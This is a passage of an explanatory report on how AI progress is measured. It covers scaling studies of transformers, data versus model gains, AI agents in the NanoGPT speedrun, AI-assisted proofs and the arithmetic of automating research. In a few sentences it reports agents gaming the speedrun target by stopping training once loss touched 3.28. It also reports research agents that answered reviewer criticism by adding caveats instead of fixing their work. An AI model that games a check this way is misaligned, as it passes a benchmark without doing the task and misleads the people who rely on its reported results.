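The total of 3,360 is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, many other small improvements, or errors in the fitted curves could explain the gap. If small improvements explain all of it, the transformer's share falls from 72 to 59 per cent, and the two changes together still account for a majority, at 72 per cent.

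The extrapolation is a more serious weakness. The largest transformer in the scaling runs had 29 million parameters, which implies about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, and the 2023 budget is 65,000 times larger. The LSTM curve is extrapolated even further, to over 100 million times the compute of the largest LSTM run. Small errors in slope therefore change the total greatly. Making the difference between the LSTM and transformer slopes 25 per cent smaller lowers the total from 3,360 to 485, while making it 25 per cent larger raises the total to 35,860. An earlier version of the paper put the total at 6,930.

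Anson Ho, who helped produce the 22,000-fold estimate, writes in an Epoch AI newsletter that he finds these results persuasive evidence that scale matters, but that the experiments were too small to show whether the slopes stay the same in large models. The transformer's share remains large under most of the alternative assumptions that Gundlach and colleagues tried, so it is more reliable than the total.

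Scale-dependence can also make a single invention look like years of steady progress. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which developers switch to the transformer in 2018, then train ever larger models until 2025 without changing the method. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows tenfold in that time, a study that compares models with the LSTM will show a tenfold improvement in methods.

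The choice of comparison therefore matters as much as it did for Watt's royalties. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the gain of mixture-of-experts models over LSTMs grows by about 63 per cent a year as developers train larger models. The gain of mixture-of-experts models over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of 2, assuming it does not depend on scale.

Much of the transformer's 352-fold gain also depended on the chips and money that made large training runs possible. For a training run of 10^16 FLOP, all the improvements since the LSTM might be worth only about 20 times as much compute. Moore's law alone would give a factor of 32 over ten years. Similarly, Watt's condenser saved Britain little until the country had many steam engines.

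### Better data or better models?

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same collection of web text, so their experiments could not detect gains from better data. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that data produced most of the recent progress that people attribute to algorithms. His example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which performs far better than Meta's older Llama 2 despite having almost the same design and training method. He attributes the difference to Qwen3's training data, which includes a great deal of artificially generated mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 is probably better on old internet forums and spam, but nobody tests models on those subjects.

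Millidge suggested training old and new designs on old and new data to see where the gains came from. Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author, Han, published a similar experiment on the Dwarkesh Podcast website in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public model recipe and one public collection of text, then trained models with different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10^19 FLOP.

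The training recipes ranged from GPT-2's to OLMo 2's. The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, contained about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended. The newest, UltraFineWeb, consisted of pages that a trained classifier had picked from a crawl of the whole web as likely to improve a model. Patel and Han scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

Better data gave a 12.0-fold gain, and better model recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain (unrelated to the 3.7 from rebalancing). Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent. Fully independent gains would multiply to about 44 times, but improving both gave 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years, which suggests a good deal of overlap.

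Data accounts for 92 per cent of the combined gain from data and recipes, measured on a logarithmic scale, if data improves first, and 52 per cent if recipes improve first. Data contributes more than recipes in either order, but its lead could be small.

### Why the two experiments disagree

Most of the contrast with Gundlach and colleagues comes from the starting date. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so an experiment that begins with it cannot measure the gain from introducing the transformer. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) used results from the original transformer paper to estimate that gain. On translation tasks at around 10^19 FLOP, switching from earlier designs to the transformer was equivalent to using 20 to 50 times as much compute.

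If the same were true of the tests on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, an experiment starting with older designs would have found a gain of 74 to 185 from better models, compared with 12 from better data. Changing the starting date alone can reverse the ranking. The studies of solar panels had the same problem, because they began decades after the first silicon cell.

Patel and Han also chose the best balance of data and model size for every combination, which removed any gain from rebalancing. Both studies find only modest gains from model design at small scale in the years after the transformer, so they agree more about this period than a reader would expect from their headlines. Byrnes guesses that improvements to the core method since 2018, apart from rebalancing, have been worth less than a factor of 10.

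The measure of performance matters too. Loss is comparable only between models tested on the same text, split into the same tokens, and it may not fall much when a developer adds data aimed at particular skills. Test scores capture this benefit, but they favour data that resembles the tests. In the experiment, the Pile, which includes program code, patents and legal opinions, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han think this is because little of that material helps with general questions in English. A programming test might have ranked the data sets differently.

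The effect of scale is less certain. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with five filtered versions of it. Small models did better with filtered text, but for models with at least 330 million parameters that trained for long enough, the unfiltered sample gave a lower loss than any filtered version. These models also benefited from extra documents with their words in random order, perhaps because the documents still showed which words tend to occur together.

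This weakens the case for assuming that the 12-fold gain from data applies to the largest models, though filtering may still help them. Mohri and colleagues estimate that the full 240-trillion-token archive might not beat a standard filtered version until about 10^30 FLOP, some 10,000 times Forethought's figure for current training runs. They also measured loss, so filtering could continue to help with particular skills.

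Small experiments probably also understate the value of model research. Patel and Han argue that much of this research was meant to stop large training runs from failing, becoming unstable or running out of memory, rather than to save compute. Preventing these problems has almost no benefit at 10^19 FLOP.

Ho, writing for Epoch AI, concludes that both data and scale-dependence were important. He points out that models improved over a recent year in which training compute grew little, and that this is easier to explain by better data than by an old invention whose value grows with compute.

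Training a model to GPT-2's level on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 with nanochat, a recent program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold fall might combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from more efficient use of the chips and 8 from better data. These numbers are guesses that fit the total, but they illustrate how data could be the largest factor and still account for only a third of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

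### Was the transformer one idea?

The 352-fold gain is for the transformer as a whole, but many of its parts were older. Its central mechanism, attention, lets a model use any earlier token directly instead of relying on a running summary. Researchers added attention to translation models in 2014. Residual connections, which carry information past a layer unchanged, became popular in image recognition in 2015, and layer normalisation followed in 2016. The new step in 2017 was to remove the part of translation models that read tokens in sequence. A transformer could process a whole passage at once during training, which suited chips that do many calculations in parallel.

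Attention may not have been essential. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM. Like a transformer, xLSTM can process a passage in parallel during training, and it alternates layers that combine information across tokens with layers that process each token separately. In 672 training runs, using between about 3 × 10^18 and 8 × 10^22 FLOP, xLSTM consistently reached a lower loss for the same compute. Doubling the length of the text doubles the compute xLSTM needs to combine information across tokens but quadruples the compute attention needs, so developers can train a larger xLSTM with the same compute.

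Some of these researchers work for NXAI, a company that develops xLSTM, and they compared it with the design of Llama 2, not with the newest transformers. Even so, the result suggests that the steep slope came from a combination of features. The LSTM that Gundlach and colleagues used had a single layer and none of the later design changes. It reasonably represents practice before 2017, but the figure of 352 therefore measures the difference between two whole designs, not the effect of attention alone.

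It also suggests that the world might have found a substitute for the transformer, although perhaps not quickly, since xLSTM appeared seven years after the transformer and its designers borrowed from the earlier design. Never inventing the transformer might have caused a delay of several years rather than a permanent 352-fold loss.

### Reasoning models as a later large step

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI trained it partly by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful attempts. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Ho and Berg (2025) fitted a curve to the test scores of earlier GPT models to estimate how much more initial training compute GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed to match o1.

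The gain was about 9 on a set of difficult science questions. Across three science and mathematics tests and several pairs of models, estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. Reasoning training probably added less than 20 per cent to the training compute.

Ho and Berg think reasoning models were plausibly a larger step than the transformer on these tests. Their gain exceeds the older estimate of 7.2 for the transformer, but not the newer one of 352. The comparison also favors reasoning models, because about half their gain came from letting them write more before answering. Extended thinking made Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet produce 10 to 20 times as many tokens, and this extra computation recurs with every question. About a tenth of the tests that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement.

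Reasoning models still look like a second landmark because they opened a new line of improvement. Like the transformer, they combined older ideas, in this case reinforcement learning and step-by-step answers. Forethought thinks reasoning training is likely to be scale-dependent too. A small model rarely solves a hard problem, so there are few successes to reward.

### What cheap tests miss

Suppose a new method needs 25 per cent more compute than the standard one at 10^16 FLOP, so its gain is 0.8. If that gain doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, as the transformer's roughly does, it will reach about 51 at 10^22 FLOP (0.8 × 2^6). A researcher who tests ideas only at the smaller scale would reject the method.

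Something like this could have happened to the transformer, because Sanderson and colleagues cite earlier research that found LSTMs more efficient than transformers in small models. In their own experiments, methods they expected to help mainly at large scale made small models slightly worse and did about as well as the standard method in somewhat larger ones.

The mistaken advice on data and model size was also hard to detect in small training runs. Following it took about 1.2 times as much compute as necessary at 10^20 FLOP, but 7 times as much at 10^23, according to the formula that Gundlach and colleagues derived. Small tests had also helped to cause the mistake. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) found that OpenAI's researchers had left the parameters that represent individual tokens out of their parameter counts. These make up a large share of a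 small model but very little of a large one. When Pearce and Song simulated DeepMind's study at small scale with the same omission, they got results close to OpenAI's.

Cheap tests on small models can also make a method look better than it is. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) report in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* that the best new methods for adjusting parameters were 1.4 times faster than AdamW in models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times faster in models with 1.2 billion. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale and disappoint at large scale.

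The obvious remedy is to test at several sizes and extend the curve. This would have revealed the transformer's steeper slope, but it gives only a rough idea of the eventual gain, as the range from 485 to 35,860 shows. Some outcomes are also harder to forecast than others. *DataDecide* (2025) describes models of 14 sizes, trained on 25 collections of text to check how well small runs predict which collection will work best for a model with 1 billion parameters. For some tests of knowledge, small runs predicted the best collection with fairly little compute, but results on one test of social reasoning were hard to predict at any size.

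AI systems that do research face the same problem as human researchers. A single run at 10^22 FLOP uses as much compute as a million runs at 10^16, so a system that can write the code for a million ideas may have enough compute to test only one of them properly. If it selects ideas by their results in small runs, it will tend to find improvements like those in the table of components and miss an advance like the transformer. Winning entries in the NanoGPT contest, in which people and AI agents compete to train a small model quickly, also need to be tested at larger scale before anyone assumes that they help large models.

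More compute would make it easier to notice ideas whose benefits depend on scale. Forethought argues that at today's scale even a badly built transformer would obviously beat an LSTM, so discovering the transformer would take less research taste, or skill at choosing which experiments to run. A laboratory with little compute depends more on that skill.

Data may be easier to improve by trial and error. Patel and Han report that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said much of the past progress in data looks achievable by automated researchers testing one collection of text after another. They could save compute by testing on small models, but only where the best data for a small model is also the best for a large one. Filtering experiments by Mohri and colleagues show that it sometimes isn't.

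## AI agents at work: the NanoGPT speedrun and open mathematical problems

An AI agent is a model that carries out a long task by itself, using tools such as a code editor. Since late 2025, agents have helped set records in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had been competing for more than a year by then, so the contest allows an unusually direct comparison between agents and people.

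Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun train a model with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The model must reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed sample of web text. Contestants can change almost everything else, including the model's design and the code that runs it on the chips. They publish their code, so each record builds on the last. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contestants set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

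### Where the 31-fold gain came from

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, classified the 77 records by how hard each idea was to think of and where it came from. Shallow and moderate changes, such as updating a software library or training on larger batches of text as the run goes on, together made training about 21 times faster, which is 89 per cent of the total speedup on a logarithmic scale. Deeper ideas accounted for the remaining factor of about 1.5. The best known of these is Muon, a new method of adjusting a model's parameters, which cut the training time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes.

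These figures credit only the last step of each improvement. One shallow record gained 30 per cent by switching to FlexAttention, a newly released software tool that took other people a lot of skilled work to build. Ideas that contestants imported directly gave a 6.7-fold gain, ideas they adapted gave 3.0-fold, and ideas they invented gave only 1.6-fold. Some of the imported ideas may well have been deep when somebody first had them. The figures also leave out what an idea is worth elsewhere. Developers of far larger models, including the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, have adopted Muon.

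So we can't infer much from the classification about how much deep ideas matter in general. It does show that most of the gain was available to a contestant who could find known methods, adapt them and test them carefully, and current agents can do all of that.

Agents shared the credit with a human contestant for four of the 77 records. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, put the gains from two of them at about 1.2 and 0.9 per cent. Another agent noticed that the program had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months. METR rated none of the four as deep, but most recent human records were not deep either, and four records are too few to show a difference. The comparison is also limited because nobody has published how many failed attempts or how much human guidance preceded the agents' successes.

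### What a further 1 per cent costs

In July 2026 METR compared agents and people by cost. It defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and human contestants would achieve the same improvement. The agent does better than people on smaller budgets and worse on larger ones.

To estimate how long people take to cut the training time by 1 per cent, METR interviewed two contestants who had set about 30 per cent of the records between them. They had spent about 140 hours on six records that together cut the time by 9.8 per cent, which works out to about 14 hours for each 1 per cent. METR also asked an AI model to estimate the hours behind every record from its code and discussion. This gave 10 hours for each 1 per cent, or about 16 after correcting for the model's tendency to underestimate. At $150 an hour, 16 hours cost $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500.

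Most of that time went on ideas that failed. The estimate leaves out the work of researchers whose papers inspired some of the records, so the true total is probably higher. The estimate also stayed surprisingly steady while the training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. In the growth equation Bloom and colleagues used for chips, this would make β roughly zero, meaning improvement did not get harder. METR doubts that this would hold over a longer period.

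METR gave six models up to $10,000 each, including the cost of chips, to improve on the 78th record. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvement that held up in repeated testing. Claude Opus 4.8 saved about 1.5 per cent and GPT-5.5 about 1 per cent, which gave them expenditure horizons of $3,300 and $2,300. METR estimates that $10,000 of human work would have saved about 4 per cent.

The horizon depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work. If people need $10,000 for each 1 per cent gain, the horizon for Opus 4.8 rises to $14,400, and if they need only $1,000, it falls to $120. It is more certain that the agents' gains were modest. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70 per cent of their ideas but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the program, largely by varying a few settings, though it also studied its own training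 logs and found a better way to load the text. Some of the rejected ideas exploited the exact target, for example by ending training as soon as the loss touched 3.28.

### The same contest with 18 models

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (2026) reports better results. The company ran 153 attempts with 18 models on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of minutes. Some attempts lasted more than a week. The agents had no internet access and started from a method that needed 3,290 steps, when the human record was 2,600.

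| Model | Fewest steps | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% |

Newer models explain part of the contrast with METR's results, and so does the starting point. Prime Intellect's agents began well behind the record, and the changes that worked resembled published methods, so an agent could improve a lot by applying known ideas well. METR's agents began at the record, where people had already used many of those ideas. No agent in Prime Intellect's experiment beat the human record or produced a fundamentally new method.

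Almost all the models came up with the same useful ideas. They differed more in how they tested those ideas. The final loss varies by chance from one training run to the next, so a single run can make a good idea look bad. Weaker models gave up on families of ideas after one such run, or after a crash caused by their own mistakes. Stronger models repeated borderline tests, retried failed ideas when the method had changed, and removed parts that no longer helped. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that worked, it tried pairs of changes that hurt separately but helped together.

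This is part of what researchers mean by research taste, and it differed greatly between models released only months apart. The exact ranking of the models is less reliable, because two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after a day, and Prime Intellect continued only the most promising run of each model.

### Picking the low apples

Cunningham and Shetty, who both work at METR, offer a simple model of why agents can beat the best human result and yet not replace the people who achieved it. They compare an optimisation problem to an apple tree. People pick slowly but can reach every apple. An agent picks quickly but can reach only the lower ones:

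**apples left = low apples × e^(−H − A) + high apples × e^(−H)**

H is the amount spent on people multiplied by how fast they find apples, and A is the same product for agents. Spending on agents reduces only the number of low apples.

Suppose a tree has 100 apples, 40 of them within the agent's reach. For each $1,000 spent on the agent, it finds half of the remaining apples within its reach. For each $1,000 spent on people, they find 10 per cent of all the remaining apples.

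| Total spent | Picked by the agent alone | Picked by people alone | Picked with $2,000 on the agent, then people |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| $2,000 | 30 | 19 | 30 |
| $3,000 | 35 | 27 | 37 |
| $4,000 | 38 | 34 | 43 |
| $5,000 | 39 | 41 | 49 |
| $10,000 | 40 | 65 | 70 |

The agent leads at first, but people overtake it between $4,000 and $5,000, and that crossover point is the agent's expenditure horizon. The best plan is to switch from the agent to people after $2,000, because the next $1,000 would yield seven apples if spent on people and five if spent on the agent. Running a second copy of the agent afterwards doesn't help much, because it can reach only the same apples. A better model that could reach 60 of the original 100 would find up to 20 more and then stall too.

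Most models of automated research treat AI as adding researchers or making them faster, so better AI permanently raises the rate of progress. In the apple-picking model, each new generation of AI produces a single jump, after which progress returns to the human pace. Frequent releases could still make overall progress look smooth. Cunningham and Shetty estimated that agents in March 2026 could advance a well-studied problem by the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work.

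METR's runs fit this picture fairly well, but Fable 5 fits it less well because it slowed down a lot without stalling. It closed 41 per cent of the gap in its first day and another 41 percentage points over the next week or so.

The number of apples in the model is also fixed. A landmark discovery usually creates many new opportunities for small gains, some of which agents could then take, but Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that they leave this out. An apple's height represents how difficult it is for the agent, not how valuable it is, so a low apple could be a very important result.

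### Autoresearch and AlphaEvolve

Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, released in March 2026, shows how much an agent can improve training code by trial and error. The agent edits the code for a small language model, trains the model for about five minutes on one chip, keeps the edit if the loss falls, then repeats. In about two days it tried some 700 changes and kept around 20. According to Cunningham and Shetty, together these cut the time needed to reach GPT-2's level by about 11 per cent, or roughly half a per cent each. Karpathy had missed these changes when he tuned the code by hand. Most were adjustments to settings, and at least one was a different random seed, which is not really an improvement in method.

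AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, applies a similar process to many kinds of program. A language model proposes changes, an automatic test scores them, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. It found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres, which recovered 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing capacity. It also made one of the matrix multiplications used to train Google's Gemini models 23 per cent faster, which shortened their training by 1 per cent.

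A 23 per cent speed-up cuts the time for a calculation by about 19 per cent. If that shortened training by only 1 per cent, the calculation took up about 5 per cent of training time, which is the most that any speed-up of it could have saved. But saving even 1 per cent of a very expensive training run saves a lot of money.

If agents often made gains like these, well-known programs should be improving faster than before. In its note *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), METR found no clear acceleration in seven long-running series, including the speedrun, file compression and the chess program Stockfish, which has kept improving at about the same rate since 2013. METR calls this a puzzle. One possible explanation is that AI laboratories keep their best improvements secret.

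Computer security looks very different. Developers of the file-transfer program cURL disclosed 9 security flaws in 2025 and 36 in the first half of 2026. For the encryption library OpenSSL, the number rose from 6 in all of 2025 to 39 by early August 2026. The value of these discoveries rose less than their number, because many of the flaws AI found were minor. Of the 15 cURL flaws credited to AI, 12 were low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21.

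### Three mathematical results

In early 2026, AI's record in mathematics looked much like its record in the speedrun. Cunningham and Shetty quote the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that AI had helped to solve about fifty of the problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, and that some six hundred remained unsolved. Tao thought AI was good at "knocking off the easiest of the problems", but within months it had solved much harder ones.

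In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes this as the first time a language model resolved a fairly famous problem. The same month, The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had checked the proof.

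The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns rules that turn one list of numbers into another of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Roughly, the conjecture is that any such rule that passes a certain test for being reversible near every point is reversible as a whole. On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Claude Fable 5 to find a rule that passes the test but is not reversible, as Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports.

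Anyone can check such a counterexample by doing the algebra. *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that mathematicians had verified it by the next morning. Finding one can still be hard. In a post that month, Tao wrote that it was very unlikely that anyone could have found this counterexample by brute force.

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It states where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly prime numbers occur. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), a staff member who was not a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the problem and left the mathematical choices to the model. This was AI's first serious attempt at the hypothesis. Claude did not prove it, but improved a long-standing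 result on how many of the function's zeros satisfy it.

On 20 November Alpöge released a full proof, found with Claude. This time a mathematician guided the approach until Claude, in the mathematician's words, "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz). The proof also uses results that other mathematicians had published over many years. Still, Claude did much of the work that people would normally consider the hardest part.

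### A proof that a computer can check

Alpöge wrote no conventional paper. The proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. No person could have read it all, yet mathematicians certified it the next day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out what they had to establish:

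1. The hypothesis is stated correctly. Experts had already written and examined a statement of it for Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean.
2. The whole proof runs without errors. Dozens of people reproduced this.
3. The proof establishes that exact statement and not a similar one. Two independent programs compared them.
4. Every step follows from the rules of logic. Several independent programs checked this, and two of them come with proofs that they cannot accept a false result.

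Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes separate checks that reached the same conclusion.

Meanwhile, mathematicians were still working through a rival 900-page proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI and shared in draft months earlier. If that proof is also correct, AI would still deserve credit for finding a proof, but it would have brought the result forward by only months, so the world would have lost little without it.

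Computer checking also makes it practical to search for very long proofs. In an ordinary argument that long, one unnoticed early error could invalidate everything after it. Lean checks each step, so later steps can safely build on it. People spent years building Lean and Mathlib before any AI could use them this way.

### Solving a problem and understanding it

Two months before the Riemann proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to how AI companies were using famous problems to measure progress. In their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao 2026), they accept that AI can solve major problems. Yicai's Chinese news report, *25 Fields Medallists Issue a Joint Warning* (2026), summarises their argument that solving problems is a means to understanding and a rough measure of it. A famous problem matters because solving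 it usually requires new ideas, which mathematicians then explain, simplify and apply elsewhere, sometimes over decades. Producing answers ever faster could damage that process, especially if companies announce results before anyone has worked out what is new in them.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that standards of understanding have always changed. Some human proofs are already too long for any one mathematician to absorb. The classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the building blocks of symmetry, took thousands of pages and several decades.

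A proof can be valuable before any one person understands it, as Nguyen says, but the medallists' distinction matters for growth because most of a landmark discovery's value comes from the further work it makes possible. Most mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis, and hundreds of papers and books had explored what would follow from it, so confirming it changed little in practice. Most of the proof's value will come from its new methods, if other mathematicians can extract and reuse them.

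Within two days Rubinstein had written a 265-page guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems. The guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims but doesn't yet prove them in ordinary mathematical language. A much shorter version of the proof, at 76,000 lines, appeared on 25 November. AI may thus help mathematicians understand proofs faster as well as solve problems faster. But as Williams notes, it is too early to know whether the proof contains ideas that will be useful elsewhere, so this landmark result may or may not become a landmark discovery.

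### Research questions with no score

The speedrun gives agents a number to improve, and Lean checks whether a proof is valid, but much research has no such test. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from a model's training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the AI model and additional money for chips. The original researchers then graded the results as if reviewing for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

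The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering themselves, including hundreds of experiments, which most of the researchers surveyed beforehand had not expected. Their initial hypotheses were also much like those of the original researchers. But they dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours, after small and inconclusive tests. One agent planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal existed. Its reviewer called that conclusion "a huge leap".

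Kirgis and colleagues had told the agents to submit drafts to AI reviewers, and these reviewers identified many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats to their conclusions instead of changing the research, and both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

Rejecting a good idea after a weak test was also the main mistake of the weaker models in Prime Intellect's experiment. In the speedrun, a model that made this mistake could see that its score had stopped improving, but an agent working on an open question had no equally clear signal that it had given up too early.

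Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them. The graders had also answered the same questions in their own way, which may have made them less receptive to other approaches. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, but all the models were from mid-2026, and in the speedrun a single new generation made a large difference.

### Big against small, or checkable against hard to check?

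How easily and conclusively an answer can be checked fits AI's results better than the size of the advance does. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis but did not produce a publishable answer to an ordinary research question.

| Kind of work | How people check a result | What AI had achieved by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexample to a conjecture | Do the algebra, with a definite answer | Disproved the Jacobian conjecture |
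| Formal proof | Run checking programs, with a definite answer | Proved the Riemann hypothesis |
| Security flaw | Show that the flaw works | Helped to multiply the number found |
| Speedrun record | Repeat a two-minute training run many times, because results vary | Gains of about 1 per cent at the record |
| Open research question | Ask experts to judge it | Two papers, both rejected |

Checking lets an agent discard its failures. It also helps developers train the agent, because they can automatically reward a model for correct answers to mathematical problems. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable automatic judge of research could allow similar training for open questions. The AI reviewers in their experiment might be a first step towards such a judge, but both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

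The NanoGPT speedrun's results are fairly easy to check, yet agents have made only small gains there and invented no fundamentally new method. Part of the reason may be that the check is noisy. A true gain of half a per cent is hard to distinguish from luck, so agents need many runs to confirm it, and chips accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most of METR's runs. Contestants had also spent two years removing the easier inefficiencies. New training methods may also require a kind of originality that mathematical proofs do not.

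A check can also be easy to run and still measure the wrong thing. An agent that stops training as soon as the loss reaches 3.28 has met the speedrun's target without finding a better way to train models. The Fields medallists worry similarly about proofs that settle a question without adding to anyone's understanding.

The size of an advance is related to how easily it can be checked, which may be why people confuse the two. Landmark discoveries are often hard to recognise when they are new. Fluid catalytic cracking was no more profitable than older processes in 1942, and a small test could have made the transformer look worse than the LSTM. The value of an incremental improvement can usually be measured at once, in the same units as the thing it improves. Mathematics is unusual because even a very large advance can be fully checked on the day it appears.

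This evidence suggests that how much agents can speed up AI research depends on how much of that research can be tested reliably with few resources. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of the work at leading laboratories is on open questions and how much is on improving scores on known measures.

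## A research group that automates half its work: a worked calculation

Agents can speed up the parts of research that they can test with few resources, but a research group still has to do the rest. An example makes it easier to see how much faster the group's work becomes overall. An imaginary group of ten researchers is trying to improve a language model, with a fixed number of chips for experiments. A typical project takes them 100 working days.

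### Speeding up some of the steps

Coding takes 40 of the 100 days. If AI makes coding ten times faster, coding takes 4 days and the whole project takes 64, so the group works about 1.6 times as fast (100 ÷ 64).

| Step | Days at first | Coding ten times faster | Half the work instant | All but one step instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Writing up results | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
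| Running experiments | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Interpreting results | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Choosing the next question | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Total** | **100** | **64** | **50** | **10** |
| **Speed of the group** | **1** | **1.6** | **2** | **10** |

In general, if a share p of the time becomes s times faster:

**speed of the whole = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s)**

Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law. Once coding is ten times faster, making it instant raises the group's speed only from 1.56 to 1.67. Making the write-up of results instant instead would raise it to 1.85, even though that step takes only ten days.

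The value of automating a step also depends on what the group has already automated. Making interpretation instant always saves ten days. If the group does this first, a project takes 90 days instead of 100, so the group works about 1.1 times as fast. If only interpretation and the choice of question are left, the same change cuts a project from 20 days to 10 and doubles the group's speed. Steady automation could therefore produce disappointing speedups for years before producing dramatic ones.

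In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones apply similar reasoning to research across the whole economy. In their model, research consists of many necessary tasks, and when machines take over some of them, people move to the ones that remain.

Suppose the group automates a tenth of its remaining human work every year. It then gets about 11 per cent faster each year (1 ÷ 0.9), and after 22 years it is ten times as fast. As Clancy explains, growth in such a model depends on how quickly automation spreads, not on how much of the work is already automated. Full automation is the exception, because once machines do all the research, a growing economy can build more of them and a shortage of people no longer holds research back.

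In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones calls the remaining human tasks weak links. Computers invert matrices extremely fast, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Jones argues that growth will not speed up much until machines do the vast majority of these tasks.

Some historical evidence suggests that spreading automation to new tasks matters more than improving the machines that do old ones. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that American businesses would have lost 87 per cent of their TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 if they had automated no new tasks in that time, while their existing machines improved as they actually did. The estimate is rough, because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to work out which tasks industries had automated and when, a measurement they call "heroic".

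Better AI may both get more research out of the same computing and shrink the share of tasks that only people can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models each advance in AI as doing both, but it leaves out the computing that experiments need, which can be just as scarce as people.

### When the chips are already busy

The calculation so far assumes spare chip capacity. Experiments took only 30 of the 100 days, so the chips were idle for the other 70 and could have handled more projects. If the chips were already in constant use, finishing the code sooner would only lengthen the queue for them.

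The group could still use its extra labour to get more out of each experiment. Researchers could plan experiments more carefully, catch bugs before a run starts and analyse the results more thoroughly. How far this can go depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing, or how easily one can replace the other. Economists write it as σ (sigma) and often use this formula:

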